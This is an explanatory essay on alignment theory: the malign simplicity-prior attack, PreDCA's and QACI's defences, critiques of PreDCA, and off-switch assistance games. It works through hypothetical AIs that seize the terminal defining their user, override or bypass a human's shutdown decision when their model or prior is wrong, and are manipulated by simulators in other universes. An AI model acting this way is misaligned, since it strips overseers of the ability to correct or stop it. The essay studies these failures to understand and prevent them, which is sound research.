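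Attackers' programs can also be longer than the intended one and still match its weight if there are enough of them. A 410-bit program has 1/1,024 of the weight of the intended 400-bit program, so a thousand such programs together have about as much weight as the intended one.

These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Much depends on how many bits it takes to point to the right person. The intended program has to pick out one brain or one camera on one planet. The attackers don't have to specify some of this information, because they care only about people who are using a simplicity prior to decide something important. In Xu's rough estimate, they can ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions, which would save them 30 to 40 bits.

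A formal specification would be an especially attractive target for attackers. Xu considers using a simplicity prior to define a utility function that would control the entire future. No decision could matter more to the attackers, so the function would probably represent values from some simulated universe.

### How convincing is the argument?

People have argued about this for years. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, lists ten posts written between 2018 and 2025.

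One critic argued that the attackers could never find out which part of their universe the program reads, because the rules for producing output leave no trace inside the simulated world. The critic added that for every program that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally short one writes a 0. Christiano replied that the attackers could use many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or patterns made of star-sized clumps of matter. They would rarely be right, but they would only have to do better than a rule that picks out one camera on Earth, which nobody built to be easy to find. Nobody has written these programs, so both sides are relying on estimates of their lengths.

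Another critic pointed out that no computer can calculate the simplicity prior, so attackers in a computable universe could never simulate someone using it exactly. They could simulate someone using an approximation, but if that approximation included their own universe, the simulation would always lag behind the events they wanted to influence. A commenter answered that a good guess would be enough, just as an expert can work out how to win a government's trust without building a copy of the government.

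In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth describes once thinking that if an ideal reasoner took the simulation seriously, people should too, so there was no attack. Wyeth changed position after noticing that this reasoner doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior doesn't favor data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of a star, so camera data are more surprising than they should be, and attackers could exploit this mistake. But their universe would also have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

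A theorem about prediction offers some protection. A commenter on Wyeth's post described a version for programs of limited length and running time. If the intended program takes 400 bits, the AI's total prediction loss can exceed that program's by at most 400 bits, however long it runs. In the example, the AI gives the truth a probability of about one in a million when the attackers first cheat, which adds 20 bits to its loss. The record then rules out the attackers' program. The theorem allows at most twenty errors as bad as this.

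Even one error could be too many for an AI that will control the future. Another commenter objected that a program with goals can wait indefinitely for the moment when a false prediction is most useful. The theorem helps Christiano's formula and QACI even less, because they depend on what a person would say in circumstances that never arise, so no observation will ever contradict the attackers' answer.

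Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), describes a similar attack that doesn't need a simplicity prior. People ask a truthful AI whether their president will later be happier if they fight some aliens or accept the aliens' territorial demands. The humans would easily win a war. But the AI reasons that simulations of such moments take little compute and may outnumber the real one by millions, so it is probably in a simulation. It expects most simulators to have values closer to the aliens' and to show it a contented president only if it recommends giving in, so that is what it recommends.

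Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much depends on it as well as by its probability. Humanity could lose a large part of the universe through a mistake in the real world, but very little through a mistake in a brief simulation. This works well for someone who already knows what they value, but a formal specification has to identify the user before it can be used to work out what is at stake, and the attackers interfere with that identification. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the real world in the intermediate term. That doubt is least reassuring for an AI powerful enough to justify a formal specification, since it could reason about other universes far better than people can.

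The choice of programming language could also widen the 20-bit gap or reverse it. Defenders of simplicity priors usually answer that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate a prior they can't calculate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these answers are in tension, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

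Xu suggests using this dependence on language as a defence. Designers could let precise historical data determine the language, so attackers would have to simulate that history in detail before they knew which prior to target. The extra computation might deter them. The defence fails if some universes can simulate history with little computation, or if attackers in different universes can coordinate.

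### QACI's defences

An attacker who obtained a copy of QACI's random file could store it elsewhere, next to a false answer. To stop the formula from finding the copy, Leake and Persson have it choose the earliest states of the universe in which a given method of extracting the file works. The original is older than any copy, so this argument is sound within one universe.

This defense is weaker against attackers in another universe, which has its own clock. QACI weights time steps by 1/n², so a copy that appears a million times later in the attackers' universe than the original does in ours has its weight cut by a factor of 10^12, or about 40 bits. That would more than cancel the 20-bit lead in the example, but a rival with a 60-bit lead would still win. Attackers who simulated only the last few hours before the file's creation, with false memories and records of everything earlier, might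 produce their copy no later than the original.

The penalty on running time counts heavily against hiding a civilisation inside the programs that extract and replace the file. It doesn't apply to a civilisation living in the universe those programs read from, where only the 1/n² rule counts against long histories. The general idea of penalising slow programs is known as the speed prior, and Xu thinks it might reduce the attackers' influence, since they need time to evolve, master physics and simulate other worlds. But Xu also reports an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign, because the quickest way to solve a problem may be to find another program and run it, and looking for one that is itself fast would take longer.

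Signatures wouldn't keep out attackers with vast computing power either. Even if someone finds a suitable function, anyone who can simulate Maria's whole planet could presumably calculate it as easily as her team could.

Leake and Persson considered having Maria's answer define a utility function instead of scores for actions, hoping the AI would then disregard "hijacked sims" where it could affect little of the future, but they weren't sure this would help much. They also considered tying the search more closely to the AI's own code or output, but doubted that this would prevent the failures that concerned them. For now they rely on the two identifying strings to single out the right world, but a faithful simulation of that world would also contain both strings.

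### PreDCA's defences

In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argued that the attack isn't limited to the Solomonoff prior. She expects it to threaten any AI that prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian and can reason well about what kinds of civilisation simple universes contain. Penalties on running time wouldn't remove the danger. A powerful AI needs a preference for simplicity, and designers can't safely rely on an AI staying too weak to think of the attack, so Kosoy would give up the Cartesian view.

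The earlier example shows why this could help. Suppose the intended program's 400 bits are made up of 250 for the laws of physics and 150 for the instruction that specifies whose observations to read. The attackers' 380 bits are made up of 300 for their laws and only 80 for the instruction, because they put their message somewhere easy to find. A physicalist AI describes the universe from the outside, so it doesn't need such an instruction. That leaves 250 bits against 300, which gives the intended hypothesis 2^50 (about 10^15) times the weight of the attackers'.

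But the attackers would still win if their laws took only 200 bits. Kosoy's argument removes one of their advantages, and she presented it informally, leaving the formal analysis for later.

PreDCA also needs a way to reject attackers who remain after this change. Kosoy at first planned to use a rough model of human cognition to recognise the user. Soto objected that attackers could make themselves as similar to humans as the AI's hypotheses allowed, so the model would have to be extremely precise. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary. Without it, PreDCA relies mostly on the causal loop between the AI and its user to reject these attackers.

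Suppose Nadia's loop with the AI takes one second. A simulator who reads the AI's output directly might respond in a tenth of a second. Soto's next objection was that if the rule picked the closest agent, it would pick the simulator. Kosoy answered that the rule uses a threshold. If the threshold is two seconds, both Nadia and the simulator count as users, and the AI discards any hypothesis with more than one user.

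A filter is much stronger than a penalty because it removes a hypothesis regardless of its weight. If the AI discards the attackers' 380-bit program, that program's million-to-one lead no longer matters. But any program the filter misses keeps its whole lead, so the filter has to catch every serious competing program.

Soto asked whether the attackers could alter their simulation until they were inside the threshold and Nadia wasn't. Kosoy said no, because the simulation has to match everything the AI observes, including Nadia's responses to its output. Soto pointed out that the attackers could add small delays where the AI couldn't observe them, such as inside Nadia's brain. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave her inside the threshold, since a loop of 1.1 seconds is still well under two.

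Kosoy worried more that the attackers might simulate Nadia so coarsely that the simulation pressed the right keys but no longer counted as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user, and the hypothesis would survive. Kosoy suggested allowing "coarse-grained agents" to count as possible users. The problem may also disappear if any such stand-in must contain a real agent with similar goals. She thought the answer would probably require more of the mathematics.

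More broadly, Soto doubted that any procedure designed by humans could remove every attack from the space of hypotheses. An AI must consider an enormous range of hypotheses to find the right physics, and in PreDCA its hypotheses determine its actions. Finding the safe ones might therefore be as hard as searching all possible programs for an aligned AI, which is the problem the designers started with.

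Kosoy answered that a large variety of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. Cryptographers can prove some protocols secure against every attack in a vast space, given certain assumptions, without listing the attacks. She hoped to turn her arguments into a similar theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture. Soto accepted the point.

The comparison shows that such a proof could exist. But a cryptographer starts from an exact definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as a break-in. PreDCA has no agreed definition of a coarse-grained agent, so there isn't yet a precise statement to prove.

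### Taking the terminal

Capture can also happen within our own universe. Suppose a formula defines the user as whoever has access to a particular terminal. At first that is Nadia, so the machine serves her. If her wishes are hard to satisfy, its best possible score might be 0.6. If it takes the terminal from her and gives it to a simple program that accepts any outcome, the score rises to 1. The machine could also keep the terminal and become its own user. Neither action would break a rule, because the definition doesn't mention Nadia.

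Adding a date to the definition of the user would close this gap. If the user is whoever had access at noon on launch day, nothing the machine does afterwards can change who that was. Christiano's formula, QACI and PreDCA similarly identify their users by facts from before the launch. This is the closest to proved of all the defences against capture, since it follows from the definitions.

It protects the facts about the past, but the AI still has to work out what those facts were. A commenter on Soto's summary of PreDCA noted that the AI would have to infer the user's earlier behaviour from things like photographs and the arrangement of a house. Someone could destroy or fake this evidence. Soto replied that tampering leaves traces, which a sufficiently capable AI would notice. The commenter agreed that there would be traces, but asked whether there would be enough and whether anyone could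 put a bound on the loss. Soto couldn't give a bound, but expected that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would also be too weak to do much harm.

People can also interfere before the launch. An intruder who locked Nadia out and started the machine would become PreDCA's user, just as a technician might. The designers would need to control who can start the machine.

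## What flaws have critics found in PreDCA's mathematics?

Even if the right person starts the machine and no hostile simulator interferes, PreDCA's definitions could mislead the AI about what exists or what its user wants. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022) describes several ways this might happen, and other readers have found more. Soto conceded that such criticism may be unfair, because weaknesses are easier to find in a concrete plan. He also assumed that Kosoy already knew about the problems.

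### A program that nobody started

PreDCA's AI counts a program as running if a different output would have made the world look different. Soto's counterexample uses two programs given the same set of axioms. One searches for a model, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold, which would prove them consistent. The other searches for a contradiction. No set of axioms has both, so at most one of the programs can succeed.

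Suppose Nadia runs only the first program, and it finds a model. If the second program's output had been a contradiction, there would have been no model to find, and her screen would have looked different. According to the test, the universe is therefore running the second program, although nobody started it. Soto notes that the problem remains even if both programs are certain to stop. The designers can't solve it by keeping the AI ignorant of the connection, because an AI that didn't know basic mathematics would also be wrong about the world.

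Kosoy had already acknowledged that the test detects which outputs the universe has information about, whether or not anything computes them in the usual sense. She also accepts that if a program is an uploaded human, so is any program known to be functionally equivalent to it.

Soto responded with another pair of programs. The first again searches for a model. The second simulates a person in a room with a computer that gives them an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and the program outputs whether the person screamed. If one of the searches is sure to finish in time, each program's output reveals the other's. Soto asked whether an AI that saw only the first program running would conclude that a person was in the room.

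Kosoy said it wouldn't, because a person in a room, real or simulated, involves many more computations than the one that determines whether they screamed, including everything else they do in the meantime. The search for a model contains no information about those other computations, so the bridge transform wouldn't count them as running. Soto accepted this answer.

The AI therefore shouldn't mistake a mathematical search for a person. But the test still doesn't depend on how the information came to be in the universe. A table listing everything Nadia would do in every possible situation would seem to count as Nadia, even if nothing ever read it. Some philosophers would accept that, but many people would not. The specification fixes the answer before the AI learns anything about what Nadia thinks.

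### No world worse than an empty one

Until 2025, Kosoy's theory obeyed the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make a world worse. She explained it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room (R) and being in a green room (G). If L is the agent's loss, with lower being better, the principle requires:

L(neither) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(G) ≥ L(both)

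The agent can prefer one room to the other, but it can't rank any world below one with neither experience or above one with both. If the red room were a torture chamber, the agent could be indifferent to it but could not give it negative value.

About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that the "strongest objection to this formalism" was "the apparent contradiction between the monotonicity principle and the sort of preferences humans have". Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim. When a reader asked how the theory could model people, who can easily imagine fates worse than death, she answered that she didn't know, and listed six possibilities:

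- The framework is wrong.
- It needs an extension, though the obvious ones looked ugly and might break other things.
- People are not physicalist agents, so the theory can describe an AI but not its user.
- People aren't physicalist agents, but with enough thought they would come to believe in a simulator or god who is one.
- The universe has room for only so many computations, so running a bad one takes space from a good one.
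- People are mistaken in thinking that hell is worse than death, perhaps because nobody in hell is conscious.

David Matolcsi, who studied the theory under Kosoy during a fellowship, attacked the argument about limited room. Under that argument, the AI would avoid torture because it wastes space, which is a weak reason. The AI would accept tormenting people for eons if an ice cream came with it, since the ice cream has some value and the torment has no negative value. It might also put everyone on Earth in labour camps to launch its space probes slightly sooner, because it could then reach more of the universe and run more happy computations later. Matolcsi said he would rather have an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips than one that couldn't rank anything as worse than non-existence.

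He also argued that the problem extends beyond Kosoy's theory of physics, because an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case that its hypotheses allow. If it knows nothing about the inside of quarks, it has to allow that they might be full of tiny simulations of every possible torture. Suppose the badness of n identical tortures grows with the square root of n. The first adds 1 to the total, but if there are already a trillion, one more adds only about 0.0000005. The worst case doesn't include quarks full of ice cream, because that would be good, so a child's ice cream keeps its full value. The agent then accepts one more torture in exchange for the ice cream, even though its utility function counts torture as bad.

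Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Her theory allowed that because doing so gave hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refined its picture of the world. She suspected these properties were important for learning but didn't know whether they were necessary.

The "conservative" bridge transform of April 2025, which removed the principle from the theory, supports her reply. Soto had expected that removing it would take an unlikely breakthrough, and Matolcsi saw no way to do it without changing the whole machinery. They were right that a small adjustment wouldn't be enough, since the revision replaced the theory's central operation. But it kept the rest of the theory and the steps of the protocol.

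Part of Matolcsi's general argument may also still hold. The AI still plans for the worst case, so a hypothesis that left the physics inside quarks completely open might again allow for torture there. This depends on how tightly the AI's hypotheses constrain the parts of the world it hasn't observed, and nobody has specified those hypotheses yet.

### Two copies count as one

In Kosoy's theory, the number of times the universe runs a given computation isn't well defined, so no goal can depend on it. Soto calls this a defining property of the framework and grants that Kosoy has valid philosophical arguments for it.

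Matolcsi, although a critic, shares some of the intuition behind it. If a computer simulates a person being tortured and double-checks every step, it in effect runs the program twice. He doubts that this is twice as bad as running it without the checks, or that wider wires would make it any worse. Most people he asked agreed that the badness grows more slowly than the number of identical copies.

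However, that is a much weaker claim than the theory requires. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, a million copies are a thousand times as bad as one, whereas in Kosoy's framework they are exactly as bad as one. Some people reject even the weaker claim. A utilitarian who commented on Matolcsi's argument thought devaluing copies would amount to making curiosity an end in itself, since the AI would keep inventing new kinds of minds when it could be making more of the happiest kind.

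Suppose a company runs the same simulated day of misery on a million servers, and Nadia thinks this is far worse than running it on one. PreDCA's AI would have to represent her values with a utility function that can't express the difference. Soto argues that this is a problem even if Kosoy is right about copies, because the user will probably still have ordinary intuitions about them. The AI would be trying to infer those intuitions with a framework that contradicts them.

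Timing also makes no difference under the theory. Matolcsi noted that an AI could simulate the moments of someone's life a thousand years apart, on different computers and to some extent out of order, without making the world any worse by the AI's standards. He saw no good reason for an AI to do this, but the possibility made him more reluctant to accept that everything valuable is a computation. He also thought that most people would be less sympathetic to that idea than he was, and that building it into an AI capable of conquering the world would therefore be undemocratic.

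The 2025 revision doesn't change any of this, because goals still concern computations and their outputs. The problem hardly arises among living people, since no two have exactly the same experiences. It would become serious if many minds were software that anyone could duplicate, and an AI of this kind might well bring about that future.

### A goal that is only a description of behaviour

A reader of the protocol asked whether the goal PreDCA infers, the one with the highest weight 2^(g − K(U)), might be "act exactly as this brain acts".

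In the earlier example, growing healthy tomatoes (U1) had a weight of 1/4, and being outdoors (U2) had a weight of 1/8. A third candidate, U3, is the goal of doing exactly what Nadia does. Suppose her record consists of twenty choices with four options each. If all sequences of choices are equally likely, one random policy in 4^20, or 2^40, matches her completely. Listing the choices one by one would take 40 bits, but because Nadia has habits, a program can describe her choices in 30. The weight of U3 is then 2^(40 − 30), or 1,024, and it gets more than 99.9% of the probability. Even for the better gardener, whose success gave U1 a weight of 256, U3 would have four times the weight of U1.

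An AI that adopted U3 would aim only for whoever was in Nadia's place to behave as she does. It would have no reason to grow better tomatoes or cure a disease.

The reader's worry assumed that the record contains more choices than there are bits in a description of the brain. Another commenter thought this assumption was unnecessary, because each additional choice lengthens the goal by one symbol but makes a chance match N times less likely, where N is the number of options. That isn't quite right, because picking one of four options takes two bits, which divide the weight by four and exactly cancel the gain. U3 gains an advantage only if her behaviour has patterns that a program can compress. But the original assumption guarantees this in the long run, since a description of her brain has a fixed length and the record of her choices keeps growing.

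Drawing random policies from the simplicity prior that Kosoy and Appel proposed would cut the weight of U3 to about 1, and the 2023 agency measure has the same effect. The designers can therefore avoid this objection by choosing a different distribution.

A related objection is harder to answer. Another reader compared a crude goal, happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, with happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. The wiser goal presumably rules out putting everyone's brain in a vat and flooding it with pleasant chemicals, but it probably also takes longer to describe. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both goals about equally well, so the formula gives more weight to the one with the shorter description. If the crude goal took 20 bits to describe and the wiser one 35, the crude goal would get 2^15, or 32,768, times as much weight.

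Kosoy gave a partial answer in an exchange with Yudkowsky, who thought it would be extremely difficult to use only data from safe situations to learn what people want in situations far from any they have faced. She thought the problem was tricky but probably tractable, because under PreDCA the AI considers the program a person is running and not just what they have done, which gives it much more evidence about new situations. If Nadia's program would refuse the vat, it does badly by the crude goal in a world where someone offers her one, and this counts against the crude goal. For PreDCA to favor the wiser goal, her success would have to be more than 32,768 times harder to match by chance under that goal than under the crude one.

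This works only if the AI has found the right program for Nadia and that program would refuse. Many people choose badly in unfamiliar situations, and the formula treats a bad choice as evidence of what they want unless another goal explains their behaviour much better. Christiano's formula includes a period of reflection in which Nadia could correct the mistake, but PreDCA doesn't.

### Fixing the preferences of the present

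Soto's broadest objection is that PreDCA might permanently lock in the flaws of present-day people. He says Kosoy thinks some lock-in is inevitable. She doubts that people can safely leave the important decisions to future generations, so she looks for the best lock-in available by working out what agency and preferences are.

If PreDCA works, it will lock in the user's values, including any wish for future generations to make their own choices, which the AI will protect. Soto worries about the rest of the user's utility function, which the AI would infer from "extremely messy patterns and behaviors". He doubts that any theory could reliably separate what nearly everyone values from the quirks of one civilisation, because the biases may be too numerous and too systematic.

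For example, suppose Nadia eats meat from factory farms out of habit, but would stop if she thought hard about animal suffering. A goal that includes animal welfare is longer than one that leaves it out, and her behaviour does little to achieve that longer goal, so the formula would tend to infer that she doesn't care about animals. An AI that acted on this inference for the whole future would preserve a habit she might have given up within a year.

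Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, she cares about satisfying her current preferences, which may include the long-term flourishing of humanity, and sees no further "potential" worth protecting if nobody's preferences favour it. Soto thought most effective altruists would disagree. Kosoy agreed that they would, and said most of them were confused about ethics.

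Kosoy's reply is consistent, and it answers the objection that the AI shouldn't serve present preferences at all, but it doesn't resolve the case of Nadia's diet. If Nadia would disown the habit, an AI that preserves it has misread her preferences even by Kosoy's standard. Other people also have to live with the result, and they have no reason to accept Nadia's quirks just because they are really hers.

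### Matolcsi's review of the wider theory

In 2023, toward the end of a three-and-a-half-month fellowship, Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, the mathematics behind PreDCA. Kosoy had told the AXRP podcast that the theory was meant to analyse learning systems that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Matolcsi thought it improved on the standard approach to this problem, although it was unclear by how much. He also thought it dealt well with puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's decision in advance.

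But he had expected more results. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few proofs that an infra-Bayesian agent has a desirable property that earlier models lack. The theory also had no solution for what he considered the most serious defect of existing models, their handling of traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm and that an agent can identify only by trying them. He didn't blame Kosoy for the gaps, since essentially two people had worked on a hard problem for a few years.

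Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could learn much about real agents from a theory of ideal ones. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but a better theory of ideal decision-making wouldn't have helped British generals predict his movements or helped his schoolteacher make him peaceful. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AIs to be collections of rough heuristics, as Napoleon was.

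Kosoy's plan doesn't require today's systems to be close to ideal. She told Soto that deep learning, the method behind current AI, probably has mathematical guarantees that nobody has identified. Researchers could find those guarantees and modify them, or design a new algorithm with the right ones from the start. She was cautiously optimistic, partly because searching for an algorithm is easier when researchers know exactly which property it should have. Matolcsi expected methods nobody understands to produce a transformative AI first. They disagree about timing, and the rapid progress of AI since 2023 favours Matolcsi.

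Matolcsi's last main objection was that nobody could foresee enough of an AI's surprising discoveries to trust it to maximise a predetermined value. For example, an AI might work out that, long after the stars have burned out, random fluctuations will produce short-lived conscious brains, and that by its utility function these matter more than anything on Earth. Matolcsi would want it to report this and wait for people to decide what to do, but a PreDCA-style AI would act on it. Kosoy answered that she was proposing research directions, not calling for anyone to build such a machine on her first set of assumptions. She said people were nowhere near confident enough for that, and that working out the mathematics was the best way to become so.

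Few people can check the mathematics because it is so difficult. Matolcsi reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original series of posts, and he found it a huge struggle to calculate even the simplest toy example in the physicalist version. The opening post of the series, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, now has a note advising against using it as an introduction, partly because its notation is obsolete. A year after publishing the physicalist theory, Kosoy wrote that she had found no new problems with it, but this is weak evidence that none existed, given how few people were qualified to find them.

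### Repairable details and faults in the foundation

The brain-copy problem is minor, because a different distribution over policies removes it without any other change to PreDCA. Monotonicity looked like a fundamental flaw until 2025, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any of the remaining problems unfixable. It is harder to tell whether the preference for crude goals is minor or fundamental. It might disappear if the AI tests each candidate goal against enough unfamiliar situations, but nobody has shown that it would.

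PreDCA's foundation defines goals over the outputs of computations. This definition lets a goal survive when the AI changes its theory of physics, but it also gives rise to the test for running programs and the missing count of copies. To count copies, a designer would have to say what makes two physical events separate runs of one program. That would probably require referring to space, time or matter, which would make the goal depend on the AI's ontology again.

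Lock-in is an equally basic problem, although it isn't a mathematical error. It follows from the rule that keeps the AI from manipulating its user. If the AI also considered how Nadia's views changed after the launch, it could learn that she had stopped eating meat, but it would then have a reason to influence her beliefs.

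## What happens in assistance games when the model of the human is wrong?

PreDCA's AI infers Nadia's wants from what she did before the launch. In an assistance game, the machine goes on learning about them afterwards, from what she does while it works beside her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game in 2016 by these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
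- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players, in which θ stands for what the human wants
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only Nadia sees θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, they observe the state, act, and see the other's action. If the robot learns that she wants coffee every morning, it fetches coffee for her but doesn't start wanting any itself. Because θ stays the same throughout the game, the robot can't raise its score by changing what she wants.

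Because Nadia and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it what she values. In one of the original examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to Nadia and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she makes whatever is worth most to her learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it started with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, it now estimates a paperclip's worth at 0.75 and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

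To interpret such hints, the robot needs a model of how Nadia's actions depend on what she wants. The designers supply both this model and the prior.

### Why an uncertain machine leaves its off switch alone

The best-known result about these games concerns a robot that could stop people from switching it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the robot three options. It can carry out a plan at once, without asking Nadia. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

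Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to Nadia and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and Nadia knows what the plan is worth, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than acting at once.

In general, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of the expected gain from the good outcomes (8 here) and the expected loss from the bad ones (4 here). With a perfectly rational human, it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. The robot doesn't need a special rule to make it obey, because Nadia's decision gives it information it lacks.

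But people make mistakes. The last column of this table shows what waiting is worth if Nadia makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the plan is harmful | Act at once | Wait for a perfect Nadia | Wait for a Nadia who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the first row, the robot would still wait for Nadia even if she were wrong almost a third of the time. In the second, it would override her if she were wrong more than about 2% of the time. Overriding is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

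Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants chooses worse plans, and in the paper's simulations the loss was greater when the robot had more options.

The original analysis of human error also assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) identifies a bigger assumption, that the AI is already trying to maximise a human's utility. How to build such an AI is still an open problem.

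### A wrong prior and a wrong human

With the same numbers, a mistake by the designers can remove the robot's reason to wait. Suppose Nadia makes the wrong choice only 1% of the time, but the designers set the figure at 40% in the robot's model of her. The robot values waiting at 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 it expects from acting at once, so it bypasses her. With the right model, it would have valued waiting at 7.88.

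Or suppose the designers never imagined that the plan could do harm, and set the prior probability of harm to zero. The last row of the table shows this case. If Nadia reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar failure caused by a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the human advises. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5 per game. No other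 outcome is worth more than 2, so the average payoff is negative.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because a faulty robot always expects a higher payoff from continuing. Programming the robot to obey the switch without deliberating helps, because the human can then recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can reach the same outcome by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route, because people occasionally press switches by accident.

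Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. The theorems about deference still hold, because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about θ from what it sees. But people want an off switch mainly in case something goes wrong with the machine, and an error in its reward function or prior is one of the likelier faults.

Letting a robot act independently only after its model has predicted the human's choices well for a while is a sensible precaution, but it can fail. Carey gives the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". It sees the human choose "a" every time, so it gives its model a perfect score. Then it takes over and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey an instruction to shut down.

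### When there is nothing left to learn

The table also illustrates an objection that applies even when the robot is programmed correctly. As the robot becomes surer of what Nadia wants, the advantage of waiting for a perfect Nadia falls from 4 to 0.2 to zero, and with an imperfect Nadia it becomes negative. A robot that has learned all it can from her no longer has a reason to defer. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

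This does little harm if what the robot learned is true, although Nadia may still know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. The danger is that the robot is confident and wrong, which can happen when her real θ isn't among the values the designers supplied. Watching her for longer doesn't solve this, because the robot will usually settle on whichever candidate fits her behaviour best and become increasingly sure of it.

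Staying uncertain isn't always enough either. If the robot still gives the plan a 20% chance of being harmful but thinks Nadia knows no more about the plan than it does, it learns nothing when she presses the switch, and waiting is no better than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found that uncertainty about the human's utility is necessary for an AI to leave its switch alone, even when the human is only boundedly rational, but these cases show that it isn't sufficient.

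### Wants or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's wants and the right model of that person. Designers therefore can't avoid the damage a wrong model does just by having the robot learn both from Nadia's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

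Suppose Nadia buys a lottery ticket every week. She may want money and overestimate her chances. She may understand the odds perfectly and enjoy the suspense. Or she may want to be poor, but plan as if she wanted the opposite. All three explanations predict the same purchases, so nobody could tell which is right by watching her buy more tickets. For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into exactly what Nadia does. The problem remains even if the AI knows what she would do in every possible situation. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

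A simplicity prior would seem to be the obvious way to eliminate the absurd accounts, but it doesn't. Any program for a planner and a reward function can be turned into a program for Nadia's policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. From her policy, a little more code produces three empty accounts of her:

- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her do what she does regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
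- She gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible account. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Nadia wants from its exact opposite.

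These results hold for any programming language that can express the necessary operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the empty ones, because it would have to describe many biases in detail. For example, seeing the last digits of their own social security number affects how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If an empty account of Nadia takes 1,020 bits and a sensible one takes 1,300, the prior favours the empty account by a factor of 2^280.

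PreDCA avoids the reversed account because it favours some planners over others. It gives weight to goals that Nadia achieves much better than chance, and she would be very bad at achieving the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as reasonable behaviour that can't be learned from observation. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. But PreDCA's assumption can still lead it to treat a habit as a want, as it might with Nadia's diet.

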